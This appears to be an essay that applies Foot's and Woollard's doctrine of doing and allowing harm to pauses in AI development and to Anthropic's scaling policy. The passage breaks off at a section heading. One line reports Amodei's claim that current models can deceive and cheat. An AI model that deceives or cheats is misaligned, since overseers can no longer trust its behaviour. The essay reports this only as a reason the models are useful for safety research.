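# Does Slowing AI Do Harm or Allow It? Protective Barriers and the Normal Course of Events

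## Doing harm, allowing harm, and the forms that AI restraint takes

The doctrine of doing and allowing holds that doing harm is harder to justify than merely allowing the same harm. People often take this for granted in everyday moral judgments. Fiona Woollard observed in *Doing and Allowing, Threats and Sequences* (2008) that someone rushing to an important meeting may not knock people over on the way, but need not stop to catch a person who is falling. Consequentialists, who judge conduct only by its results, reject the doctrine. Almost all of their opponents accept some version of it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*.

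Slowing AI development can leave some people worse off than they would otherwise have been. A medicine that a more capable system would have helped to find may arrive years late. A company with weak precautions may reach a dangerous capability first because a more careful rival held back. If such harms occur, the people who slowed AI either did them or allowed them, and the doctrine requires a stronger justification for doing harm than for allowing it.

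### The mountain-rescue pair

Woollard's *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* (2012) begins with a mountain rescue worker who is driving two badly injured men, Alistair and Bryan, to hospital. The worker comes across another man, Charlie, stuck on the hillside with a large boulder rolling towards him. If the worker stopped to free Charlie, Alistair and Bryan would die because of the delay. Driving on would save them but leave the boulder to crush Charlie. Woollard takes it that the worker may drive on.

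Now suppose instead that the boulder blocks the road, and the worker can reach the hospital in time only by pushing it towards Charlie, which will kill him. If the worker abandons the journey, somebody will eventually rescue Charlie, but Alistair and Bryan will die. Here it seems wrong to push, even though the choice is still between one death and two. The difference lies in how the worker's conduct is connected to Charlie's death. Defenders of the doctrine conclude that saving two people can justify allowing one person to die when it would not justify killing him.

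The claim that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it is narrower than the claim that doing harm is worse, and a well-known objection depends on treating them as the same. The philosopher James Rachels described two men who each want a young cousin dead. Smith drowns the boy in the bath. Jones intends to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Jones seems no better than Smith, and Rachels inferred that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. In *Killing and Starving to Death*, he applied this conclusion to people in rich countries who could give to famine relief and don't.

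Warren Quinn, who defended the doctrine, answered with an analogy about privacy. The police can enter a home without permission on grounds that would not excuse an ordinary citizen, yet an unjustified police break-in is, if anything, worse than a citizen's. Similarly, letting someone die may require much less justification than killing, but an unjustified letting die is as bad as an unjustified killing. Jones had no justification at all, so his case is a poor test of how much he needed. The reply seems right, and it also applies to AI, since a slowdown that merely allows harm may still be indefensible.

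Philippa Foot, who began the modern debate, based the doctrine on a distinction between rights against interference and the rights people sometimes have to goods or services. In *Killing and Letting Die*, she held that it typically takes more to justify interfering with someone than to justify withholding help. Quinn added that if others may injure a man whenever they stand to gain more than he stands to lose, his body is not really his and belongs in effect to the community. Frances Howard-Snyder objected that one could as well give priority to rights over the upper half of the body, and that Quinn had not shown what makes rights against interference special.

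Rejecting the doctrine also has consequences that are hard to accept. Woollard points out that if doing harm and allowing it are morally equivalent, then either people may kill to protect their personal projects, as they now let strangers die to protect them, or they must constantly make sacrifices to save others. Few people live as though they accept either conclusion.

### Foot's four relations to a harmful sequence

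The doctrine is of little use without a way to tell doing from allowing. Foot began with the idea that people think of a particular harm as the result of a particular sequence of events, as when a coroner finds that someone died of poisoning. A harmful sequence is the chain of facts that leads to the harm, not the background conditions that let the chain run. In the developed form of her account, an agent can be related to a harmful sequence in four ways.

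- To *initiate* a sequence is to set it going. A vehicle stands without brakes at the top of a slope, somebody pushes it, and it rolls over a cliff.
- To *sustain* a sequence is to keep it going when it would otherwise have stopped. A heavy ball is already rolling towards a trapped man, and somebody gives it the extra momentum it needs to kill him.
- To *enable* a sequence is to remove an obstacle that would have halted it. The vehicle is rolling towards a rock that will stop it, and somebody kicks the rock away.
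- To *forbear to prevent* a sequence is to leave it alone when one could step in. The vehicle is rolling, and a bystander who could put a rock in its way does not.

Foot counts initiating or sustaining a harmful sequence as doing harm, and enabling one or forbearing to prevent it as allowing harm. Woollard uses Jonathan Bennett's vehicle cases to show what the members of each group have in common. Someone's behaviour is part of the sequence when they initiate or sustain it. When they enable it or forbear to prevent it, their behaviour affects whether the sequence continues but is not part of it.

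In all four cases, the harm would not have happened if the agent had behaved differently. So even if people would have lived had you not slowed things down, that does not settle whether the slowdown did the harm or allowed it. An agent can also do harm without making a difference to the outcome. In a case adapted from Howard-Snyder, Sassan shoots Victor just before another assassin, Baxter, would have shot him with exactly the same effect. Sassan kills Victor even though Victor would have died anyway.

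The account has trouble with cases of enabling. Kicking away a rock may count as allowing harm, but someone who pulls the safety net from under a falling acrobat has surely done harm, even though he too has only removed an obstacle. Foot offered no rule for separating such cases. Woollard's test, which depends on whose barrier the agent removed, is meant to fill that gap. In this literature, a barrier is anything that would stop a harmful sequence before it reached the victim.

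### What the distinction is not

Foot held that the distinction between doing and allowing harm differs from the distinction between action and inaction. *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967) gives the example of an actor who stays away on the night of the play. Normally, he has ruined the evening himself rather than merely let something else ruin it, so he does harm through inaction. Bennett gave an example of the reverse, in which a donor calls his attorney to cancel a direct debit and a starving child dies for want of the money. The donor has acted, but he seems only to have allowed the death. Philosophers dispute both verdicts, and Quinn based his whole analysis on action and inaction. If Foot is right, a government that orders a halt to AI training has acted but has not necessarily done harm, and a company that declines to train a model could still be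 doing harm.

Whether a harm is intended is also a separate question from whether it is done or allowed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* describes the principle that it is sometimes permissible to cause as a foreseen side effect a harm that it would be wrong to cause as a means. A man who lets a child drown in order to inherit the child's fortune intends the death but allows it, while a driver who swerves to avoid a crowd and hits one pedestrian kills without intending to. People who propose slowing AI don't want cures to come late, but that does not show that the delay merely allows the resulting deaths.

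Finally, whether an act does harm or allows it does not settle whether the act is wrong. A parent who fails to feed a child allows a death and acts appallingly, while a person who kills in self-defence does harm and may be justified. If people called something a killing only after deciding to condemn it, the doctrine would be true by definition and would explain nothing. Slowing AI therefore has to be classified as doing or allowing harm before it is judged right or wrong, which is difficult when the subject is so heated.

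### Three forms of AI restraint

AI restraint means any decision that slows, pauses or limits the development or release of advanced AI. It takes three forms, which differ in who decides and whom the decision binds.

**Self-restraint** is a developer slowing its own work. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that it would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. Pre-training is the expensive first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of data. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, the company wanted the time to improve the model's security and alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its makers intend. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no safety incident had forced the decision, according to UA.News's *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

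**One-sided restriction** occurs when an outside party slows safety-focused developers while others continue. A safety-focused developer takes more costly precautions than its rivals, judged by what it does rather than what it says. A less careful developer would build or release comparable systems with weaker precautions. In a pure hypothetical case, a national regulator orders the most cautious laboratory in its jurisdiction to stop training new models for a year, while a less careful laboratory abroad, which the regulator cannot reach, carries on.

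Published proposals resemble a one-sided pause but don't quite match it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) discusses a short domestic pause, which could take advantage of the fact that most work on the most capable systems takes place in the United States. This pause would bind careful and careless American companies alike. It would be one-sided only if the American companies were the safety-focused ones and less careful developers elsewhere kept going.

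**Joint slowdown** means that all the leading developers slow together, by agreement or by law. Amodei has suggested that Congress require every laboratory to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports this proposal alongside similar calls from his competitors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a far more drastic version, a worldwide halt, on the ground that anyone who built a superintelligence, anywhere, would threaten everyone. It suggests that even a five-year pause might be too short.

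A joint slowdown is still only a proposal. The four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another in September 2026 (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026), but by early December the United States had no new law to hold them to it. In theory, each laboratory could have slowed down on its own at any time. Huamani and Chan, in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), attribute the preference for collective measures largely to competition among the companies and between the United States and China.

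The same measure can take different forms depending on whom it binds. Alongside its delay, Anthropic adopted an experimental 14-day wait before using a new frontier model in research meant to make later models more capable, which is self-restraint. A legal waiting period for every leading laboratory would be a joint slowdown, and one that a regulator imposed on Anthropic alone, while less careful laboratories carried on, would be a one-sided restriction. Under self-restraint a company holds back its own work, while under the other two a government holds back someone else's, so one form of restraint could do harm where another merely allows it.

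### The two questions

Restraint may do harm rather than allow it if it removes a protection that people had a claim to. Suppose that a safety-focused developer, by staying ahead, prevents a less careful one from harming the public. Halting the careful developer then resembles kicking the rock out of the vehicle's path, which Foot counts as enabling harm, and so as allowing it. But if the public was entitled to that protection, as the acrobat was entitled to the net, the halt looks more like doing harm. The answer depends largely on whether the protection exists and on what could give anyone a claim to it.

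Judgements about who did what depend on what we take to be the normal course of events without the conduct being judged. If that course includes rapid progress in AI, a pause looks like an intrusion and the missing cures look like losses it inflicted. If it consists of people living without systems that nobody has yet built, a pause leaves them where they were, and the diseases that kill them were already under way. Foot and Woollard used examples involving boulders and safety nets and did not discuss AI policy, so applying their accounts to a pause means extending them.

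Suppose an official expects a year's slowdown to save two lives for every one lost because of it, the same ratio as in the rescue worker's case. If the slowdown only allows the deaths, the official is like the worker who drives past Charlie, and the greater number of lives saved may be reason enough to slow down. If the slowdown does harm, the official is like the worker with both hands on the boulder, and saving two lives for each one lost is not enough to justify it.

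Some opponents of restraint already treat the matter as settled. In a manifesto reported by Fortune (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that people will die if AI is slowed at all, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". Foot would not have rejected the word merely because the deaths came from an omission, since a man can murder his child by starving it. But a father has a duty to feed his child, so Andreessen's charge needs either a similar duty to build AI quickly or an argument that slowing it does harm. Without one of these, a slowdown that allows some deaths in order to prevent more can be justified by the same kind of reason that permits the rescue worker to drive on.

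## Woollard's test for when removing a barrier is doing harm

Woollard set out her test in her book *Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015). It is meant to distinguish kicking a rock out of a vehicle's path from pulling the net from under an acrobat, which Foot's account could not do.

Woollard keeps Foot's harmful sequences and adds a rule for deciding which facts belong to them. In *On Doing and Allowing Harm*, her interview with Marshall, she describes lightning striking a tree, which falls on a man, Jones, and crushes his skull. Someone explaining the death would mention the lightning and the tree but not Jones's lack of steel armour, which is only a background condition even though armour would have saved him.

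The links in a sequence don't have to be physical. Woollard (2019), in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*, points out that making an online donation or passing a new law can be part of an unbroken sequence, although neither transfers energy as a push does. So a legal order to stop training an AI model could also be a link in a harmful sequence.

### The procedure

Blair (2015), in *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, explains the test's three steps in enough detail for a reader to apply them.

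1. Find the fact about the agent's behaviour that the harm depends on.
2. List the facts that connect it to the harm.
3. Decide whether each of these facts, including the one about the agent, is substantial, meaning fit to be a link in a harmful sequence.

If they are all substantial, the agent does harm. If the connection runs only through a non-substantial fact, the agent allows it.

The relevant fact about the agent must make a difference to what comes next in the sequence. Suppose a vase on the table next to you starts to fall, and you sit there and let it break. You didn't move and you didn't catch it, but the relevant fact is that you didn't catch it, because if you had merely moved, the vase would still have hit the floor. The fact need not make a difference to whether the harm happens in the end, as the case of the two assassins showed.

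Woollard (2013) also gives "only" an exact meaning in *If This Is My Body*, an earlier version of the argument. One fact matters only through another if it would stop mattering as soon as the other did. Suppose the rock that somebody kicked away had been too small to stop the vehicle. Then neither its absence nor the kick would have had anything to do with the death. So the kick matters only through the absence of the rock.

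Woollard sets aside harms that result from a series of unlikely coincidences, or entirely from someone else's independent decision, because we don't usually say that the agent did or allowed them. An executioner beheaded Mary, Queen of Scots, but Elizabeth I still killed her, because he was obeying Elizabeth's order.

### Substantial and non-substantial facts

A substantial fact is about "some change or addition to the world", in a phrase of Woollard's that Blair quotes. A fact is substantial if it is positive, or if it is negative but contrary to normal presuppositions. A negative fact that agrees with normal presuppositions is non-substantial.

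A positive fact is about what is the case, and a negative fact is about what isn't. Bennett, whose idea Woollard develops, distinguished them by how informative they are. If we learn that a rock on a hillside is not in a certain car's path, it could still be almost anywhere on the hillside, so that fact is negative. If we learn that the rock is in the car's path, we have narrowed its position to a small strip of ground, so that fact is positive. Woollard also counts a fact as positive if it puts something above a certain point on a natural scale, such as a temperature over 28 degrees Celsius, according to a review of *Doing and Allowing Harm* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

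Normal presuppositions are background assumptions that people take to hold unless something unusual happens. Woollard described them to Marshall as the things we take to "go without saying". People asleep at home assume that the bedroom has oxygen in it, so a lack of oxygen disrupts the world they could reasonably expect. Nobody makes a similar assumption about a rock lying at a particular spot on a hill. Critics doubt that expectations can matter this much, especially in places where terrible things have become routine.

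### Five cases

The three simplest cases are versions of the vehicle examples with someone in the car. In *Push*, the agent pushes a stationary car, which rolls down a slope, goes over a cliff and hits the ground, killing the person inside. Each of these facts is positive, so an unbroken series of substantial facts connects the push to the death, and the agent does harm.

In *Stayback*, the car is already rolling, and the agent could move a large rock into its path but doesn't. The relevant facts are that the agent did not move the rock and that no rock was in the way. Both facts are negative, and neither contradicts anything people take for granted, so the agent allows the death.

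In *Rock*, a rock already lies in the path of the rolling car, and the agent pushes it aside. The agent's push is a positive fact, as substantial as the push in *Push*. But it matters to the death only through the fact that no rock was in the way, and that fact is no more substantial here than in *Stayback*. The agent therefore allows the death, even though they did something to bring it about. Foot reached the same verdict, and Woollard's test gives a reason for it.

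The test gives a different result for Foot's absent actor. His absence is a negative fact, but it is substantial because audiences take it for granted that the cast will turn up. The next fact, that the performance did not go ahead, counts as positive under the test. He therefore does harm, as Foot held.

The case *Oxygen* shows how much normal presuppositions can matter when somebody acts. Smith puts on an oxygen mask, walks into Jones's house and switches on a device that sucks the oxygen out of the air. Jones suffocates. As in *Rock*, a positive act leads to a death through the absence of something that would have prevented it. But Smith does harm, because the lack of oxygen in a house is contrary to normal presuppositions, whereas the lack of a rock on a slope is not.

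### When a missing barrier becomes a link

Now suppose that the rock in *Rock* belongs to the person in the car, who put it there in case the car ever rolled. Pushing it aside now seems to be doing harm, yet the missing rock is still a negative fact and nobody's expectations about hillsides have changed. Woollard's answer is that the missing rock has become a *relatively substantial* fact. The absence of a barrier to harm is relatively substantial if either of these conditions holds:

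- The barrier belongs to the victim, or to a third party who has legitimately authorised it to protect the victim.
- The victim has a non-need-based claim to the barrier, which is a claim that rests on something like ownership or a promise and not merely on needing it.

An agent who removes a barrier does harm if the barrier's absence is a relatively substantial fact, because such a fact can be a link in a harmful sequence. Removing the acrobat's net therefore does harm if he owns it or if the circus put it up to catch him, but removing a rock that happens to be on the slope does not.

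The word "relatively" is there because the same fact can be a link in one sequence and a background condition in another. Suppose Bob removes a car that was protecting Victor, and plants then grow in the ground the car used to shade. If the car was Victor's, its absence is part of the sequence leading to his death, but it is still only a background condition of the plants' growth.

Belonging in this sense is a moral relation that doesn't require full legal ownership. A car that Bob has rented or borrowed belongs to him for the time being, though he may not sell it. Woollard extends the idea to natural objects that nobody owns. Such an object counts as the victim's if the victim is obviously using it. If the victim isn't using it, Woollard groups it with the agent's own resources, so moving it merely allows harm.

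A barrier does not belong to people just because they need it or have long relied on it. Woollard imagines a man whose bank account automatically pays its interest to a starving village every month. The villagers have lived on the money for over a year. If he takes it back, he allows them to go hungry, because the money is still his. He may owe them fair notice, since they have come to depend on the income. If the money were theirs, taking it would be doing harm.

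### The Drive-Away cases

In both of Woollard's central cases, a boulder is rolling towards Victor, who cannot get out of its way. A parked car in its path would stop it, but Bob drives the car away and the boulder kills Victor. The cases differ only in who owns the car.

In both cases, Bob's driving off is a positive fact that matters to Victor's death only through the absence of the car. In *Drive-Away (Victor's Car)*, Victor's own property was protecting him, so its absence is relatively substantial and Bob does harm. In *Drive-Away (Bob's Car)*, the car protecting Victor was Bob's own, so its absence is only a background condition and Bob merely allows the death.

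To show that this matters morally, Woollard supposes that a poisonous snake has bitten Bob, who will die unless he drives to hospital immediately. She thinks he may take his own car, even though Victor is sheltering behind it, but may not take Victor's. Bob's motive and the result for Victor are the same in both cases.

Keeping the motive fixed matters because we might otherwise call a removal "killing" only because the person who did it was wicked. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* has a similar pair of cases in which a man takes a safety net from under somebody falling from a burning building because he needs it to save his wife, Violet. Woollard thinks he may do this if the net is his, but that he does harm and acts wrongly if it belongs to the person falling, even though his motive is the same.

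These cases also suggest how to complete Foot's account. If the car is Victor's, it would have stopped the boulder had nobody interfered, without requiring anything from Bob. By taking it, Bob sustains the harmful sequence, in Foot's sense. If the car is Bob's, it stops the boulder only if he goes on lending it to Victor, so by removing it he enables the sequence.

Woollard holds that the distinction between action and inaction also matters, so allowing harm by acting can be harder to justify than allowing it by doing nothing. She thinks driving your own car away is morally different from failing to fetch it in the first place. Many people would consider someone a murderer if he took away his own net merely to save its expensive frame from the heat, but not if he had never brought a net. A government might therefore need a stronger justification for removing a barrier to harm than for never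 building it, even if it would merely be allowing the harm in both cases.

### Why ownership belongs in the test

Woollard thinks ownership helps to decide whether somebody did harm. This may seem odd, because the distinction between doing and allowing looks like a description of what happened, whereas who owns a car is a matter of rights. She replies that our verdicts change with ownership in too many cases for us to dismiss them all as mistakes. She also thinks they ought to change, because the distinction is meant to mark when one person intrudes on another.

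Woollard draws on the work of Frances Kamm, who compared two drivers. One swerves into a tree to avoid hitting a pedestrian, and the other does so to save the life of a pedestrian he was not going to hit. Both sacrifice their cars, but the first driver does it to avoid intruding on the pedestrian, while in the second case the pedestrian's need intrudes on the driver.

Woollard distinguishes two kinds of imposition. An agent *causally imposes* on a victim when a sequence of substantial facts runs from the agent's behaviour to an effect on something that belongs to the victim. An agent faces *normative imposition* when morality requires him to use his body or belongings for someone else's sake. Doing harm involves causal imposition on the victim, and a duty to prevent harm imposes normatively on the person who has the duty.

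Woollard argues that for something to belong to you, you need some protection both against other people taking or damaging it and against having to give it up whenever others need it more. If anyone may drive off in your car whenever their need is greater, or if you must check that nobody needs it more before you drive to work, it is really a shared car. The doctrine of doing and allowing provides both protections because it strongly forbids other people to do harm to you and often permits you to allow harm to them. This answers Howard-Snyder's complaint that one could as well give priority to rights over the upper half of the body, since that rule would leave you without a say over the lower half.

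Woollard argues against protecting people equally from harm that others do and harm that others allow. She says equal protection would extend your authority over your body to everybody else's, because they would have to use their bodies to protect yours. You would have to do the same for them, so nobody would be free to use their own body for their own purposes. She concludes that if our bodies belong to us at all, some version of the doctrine must be true. This conclusion is conditional, but few people would deny that their bodies belong to them.

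The argument also explains why ownership decides the Drive-Away cases. We cannot say whether Bob has interfered in Victor's affairs or only withdrawn his own help until we know whose car he took. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that an analysis designed to fit our verdicts about cases must match the protections that belonging requires, particularly as Woollard allows that facts may be substantial in ways she has not discussed. That is a fair worry about normal presuppositions, which have no obvious connection with belonging, but it is less damaging to the rule about barriers, which is largely about what belongs to whom.

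A more practical objection is that property rights lapse when lives are at stake. Woollard agrees that ownership can give way. For example, you may have to drive a stranger with a heart attack to hospital even if it wrecks your car. But she argues that ownership means little if the owner's authority disappears whenever something important is at stake. If Bob had to give up his own car and die so that Victor could live, the car would not be his in any meaningful sense.

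This reply works better for some emergencies than for others. Most people would forgive Bob for taking a stranger's car to reach the hospital if nobody were sheltering behind it, so his need can outweigh ownership when the owner stands to lose only a car. In *Drive-Away (Victor's Car)*, however, Victor needs the car as badly as Bob does, and it's hard to see why he should lose his own car as well as his life. Ownership can therefore decide between equal needs even if it doesn't always outweigh need. Woollard also told Marshall that much existing property is the result of oppression and exploitation, which weakens its owners' claims. So legal title is not always enough to show that a barrier belongs to someone in the relevant sense.

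### Guns, landslides and stabbings

Guns pose a problem for the rule that removing your own barrier merely allows harm. In most guns, a catch called the sear holds back a coiled spring, and pulling the trigger moves the sear and releases the spring. If Bob shoots Victor with his own gun, he removes a barrier that he owns. The rule would treat the sear's absence as only a background condition, so Bob would merely allow Victor to die, which is absurd.

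Woollard answers that the sear not only holds the danger back but also, by pressing against the spring, helps create the force that fires the bullet. She therefore amends the test: the absence of an agent's own resource also counts as a link if the resource is itself part of the harmful sequence. This seems right. It implies that a company that switched off the only safeguard on its own dangerous machine could not say it had merely stopped protecting people, because the danger came from the machine.

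Blair raises a harder case, *Landslide*. Somebody is sitting in a car at the top of a steep slope, with a large rock at the bottom that would keep the car from going over a cliff. The agent pushes the car. As it rolls, it sets off a landslide that washes the rock away, and the car goes over the edge. The death depends on a negative fact, the absence of the rock. That absence is no more surprising than it is in *Rock*, and the victim has no claim to the rock. The test therefore seems to imply that the agent merely allowed the death, although he pushed the car towards a cliff.

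Blair shows that an action does not count as doing harm merely because it leads to the harm through positive facts. Suppose a man phones his accountant to stop a payment that would have saved a starving village. The call has positive effects, such as the accountant contacting the bank and somebody typing at a computer. If a positive fact along the way were enough, cancelling the payment would count as doing harm to the villagers. So the rolling of the car and the landslide itself are not enough to make the push in *Landslide* a case of doing harm.

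According to Blair, Woollard's own reply is to vary the facts. If somebody else had moved the rock at the last minute, so that its absence did not depend on the agent, the agent in *Rock* would have had nothing to do with the death, but in *Landslide* the death would still depend on the push. The same test works for the phone call, which would have made no difference if the village had lost the money for some other reason. Her earlier definition of mattering "solely through" another fact gives the same results. If the rock in *Landslide* had been too small to stop the car, the push would still have been fatal.

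Blair objects with an ordinary murder, in which Smith stabs Jones in the heart. Following the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer, Blair traces Jones's death to a lack of blood flow to the brain, which depends on a lack of blood flow through the right ventricle, and so on back to the knife. A lack of blood flow is a negative fact, and if that lack had not depended on Smith, Jones's death would not have either. The reply that rescues *Landslide* therefore seems to imply that Smith merely allowed Jones to die. One could say that a heart without blood flow is contrary to normal presuppositions, but Blair doubts that this would help in a place where stabbings were common.

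The rejoinder leaves out another part of the test. Jones's blood and heart belong to Jones more securely than any car belongs to Victor. Woollard holds that negative facts about the victim's own resources are relatively substantial, so the lack of blood flow can be a link in the sequence no matter how often people are stabbed, and Smith does harm. This doesn't make every failure to help a killing. If a passer-by leaves Jones to bleed, the relevant fact about the passer-by is that he didn't stop the bleeding, and that fact is non-substantial in its own right.

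The rule in Woollard's 2013 article covers any resource that belongs to the victim, so it covers Jones's blood flow even if that is part of him and not a barrier protecting him. It would be strange if taking away a man's shield did harm while stopping his heart did not. The oxygen case can be treated the same way. The air in Jones's house is a natural resource that he is obviously using, so it counts as his on Woollard's rule for unclaimed things. The test can therefore depend less on normal presuppositions than her presentation suggests. It still needs them for the absent actor, since his performance was not protecting the audience from anything.

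Blair's remaining objection is about back-up causes. Suppose you fire your gun at Smith, but if you hadn't, Jones would have fired it by remote control at the same instant. The bullet would have left the barrel whatever you did, so it's unclear which later fact depended on you. Woollard suggested looking at the sequence more closely, because some link, such as the movement of the trigger under your finger, will still depend on you. Blair thinks that a sufficiently elaborate back-up could duplicate every link. He may be right, but philosophers who analyse causation also face this difficulty, which is about what it means for one fact to depend on another.

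The rule about barriers holds up fairly well against these objections if it includes the amendment for guns and counts a victim's own body among his resources. Other philosophers reject it, either because they treat all removals of barriers alike or because they put them in a category of their own. Woollard accepts that even people who adopt the rule will often disagree about who did harm, because they disagree about what belongs to whom.

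Woollard has also applied the test to public policy. In her reply to Barry and Øverland, two philosophers who write about global poverty, she considers whether rich countries contribute to poverty when they negotiate unfavourable trade agreements. Even if the rich countries' action removed a barrier to harm or stopped one from forming, the answer also depends on who has a claim to the barrier. Their conduct looks relevantly similar to doing harm if the poor have a non-need-based claim to it, and more like merely allowing harm if the claim belongs to the rich countries. The same questions arise when a government holds back a careful AI developer, but only if the developer's lead was a barrier to harm.

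## Whether safety-focused developers protect anyone by staying in front

Defenders of safety-focused developers claim that having them in front interrupts a harmful sequence of events at some point. In the sequence people usually have in mind, a less careful developer builds a system that can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon and releases it with weak safeguards, and somebody then uses it to hurt people.

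The barrier argument works only if a careful developer protects people from systems that others build. The precautions it takes with its own systems don't support it. When Anthropic stops its models from answering questions about weapons, it protects people from Anthropic's models, much as a safety catch protects people from the gun it is fitted to. Slowing the company down does not remove that protection.

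A safety-focused developer's lead protects people only if something useful happens during that time or if the lead changes how rivals behave. Otherwise, a less careful developer that is four months behind will reach the same point four months later.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic made the argument for staying in front when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic set capability levels that would require stricter safeguards and committed not to train or release models without adequate ones. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes this as a commitment to pause. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic no longer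 commits to following the industry recommendations on its own.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that the overall risk depends on several developers, so if one paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reported.

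Cost and feasibility also played a part. In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) said a single company might be unable to put the old policy's strictest safeguards in place. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was not currently possible. That may be a good reason to drop a promise, but it does not show that Anthropic's lead protects anyone.

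The claim about the weakest developers is a prediction. In the July 2026 version of the policy, Anthropic says the situation "has not yet arisen", though the company thinks it is likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic also benefits commercially from the conclusion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that the company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic could still be right, so its argument has to be judged by the evidence.

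The policy also commits Anthropic to delaying development and release if it is clearly ahead, meaning that it has a model that can replace its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic could make a strong case that it had contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

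Under this commitment, a lead is useful because it lets the company slow down. A developer that never slowed down for fear of losing its lead would get no safety from it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that by late November 2026, Anthropic had said it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. Whether the commitment now applies therefore depends on how close its rivals are.

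OpenAI has put more weight on public rules, arguing in June 2026 that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must ultimately decide the rules and safeguards (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). If that is right, a private company's lead offers temporary protection at best.

### How long a lead lasts

Amodei wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies, which build the most capable AI systems, are "rarely more than a few months apart". Constantin quotes the remark, which Amodei made to explain why Anthropic's six-week delay was substantial. Six weeks would use up half of a three-month lead or a quarter of a six-month one. Amodei's estimate is an insider's judgement, not a measurement, but he had little reason to understate his company's lead while explaining why he was prepared to shorten it.

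The gap between the leaders and everyone else may be longer. Alberto judged in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated progress, that other companies would struggle to catch up, and that China was far behind.

The barrier argument depends on how far the careful developer is ahead of less careful ones. If the nearest rival takes similar precautions, halting one company leaves another careful company in front, and the public loses little. If the nearest rival is careless, a delay of a few months could put it ahead. A regulator would therefore need to know which developer is second and what precautions it takes.

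### Early access for software defenders

A lead could protect people most directly in computer security. Suppose a careful developer's new model is unusually good at finding flaws in software. If everybody gets the model at once, attackers can use it before anyone has fixed the flaws. The developer can instead give the model first to the people who maintain widely used software, so that they can find and fix the flaws. When a less careful developer later releases a comparable model, attackers who use it find fewer flaws to exploit.

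Here the repairs are the barrier, and the lead gives defenders time to make them. This protects people only if the careful developer reaches the capability first, defenders finish the repairs before the rival catches up, and users install them.

Some evidence suggests that a developer will accept a delay of this kind even if it loses ground to competitors. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that, according to Amodei, Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. Anthropic has since paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, which screen requests and answers for dangerous content.

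But holding a model back does not show what defenders did with the time. Constantin also reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. If one company had that much to repair, a few months is probably too short to protect most of the world's software. Giving defenders more time could plausibly prevent attacks, but there is little evidence of how many it has prevented.

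A pause in training would leave existing repairs in place, but defenders could lose the head start that the next model would have given them, if a less careful developer built a comparable one first. A pause in general release is different, because giving defenders early access already requires the developer to keep its model from the public for a while, and that delay is part of the protection.

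### Safety methods that others copy

A careful developer may also work out safety methods that its rivals adopt. Suppose somebody asks a rival's model for help making a dangerous virus, and a classifier blocks the answer. If the rival got the idea for the classifier from the careful developer, that developer helped put a barrier in the rival's product.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the wider strategy a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic publishes its methods and other companies adopt them. He argues that its good practices also attract skilled people, which gives competitors a reason to match those practices. He adds that this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI, so even the strategy's main advocate does not claim that a careful company protects the public simply by arriving first.

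Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its 2023 policy. Some companies have also introduced classifiers against biological weapons that resemble those Anthropic put into use in May 2025. The order of events fits the claim that rivals copied Anthropic, but Anthropic is assessing its own strategy, and its rivals may have been responding to the same risks and political pressure. The classifiers are better evidence of protection than the frameworks because they can block dangerous answers. A framework is a promise, and a company can rewrite it, as Anthropic has done.

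It is less clear that this protection depends on being in front. Amodei thinks a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but he accepts that the strategy still works to some extent from behind. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues from this concession that a company that can set an example from second place need not race for first. He also thinks Anthropic's standards are still far too low, so persuading everyone to meet them would not achieve enough.

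Anthropic could reply that safety researchers need access to the most capable models. This seems right in the long run, because a method that works on a weak model may fail on a strong one. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that current models already give researchers plenty to study. He writes that the models of 2023 were so limited that studying AI risks with them was like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Today's models can deceive and cheat, which he says makes them "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

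A short pause would therefore leave safety researchers with plenty to do. It might even produce more methods for others to copy, because Anthropic has been moving staff from building more capable models to safety work. A restriction that lasted for years while rivals built very different systems would do more damage, because the careful developer's research would eventually go out of date.

### Influence on rules and customers

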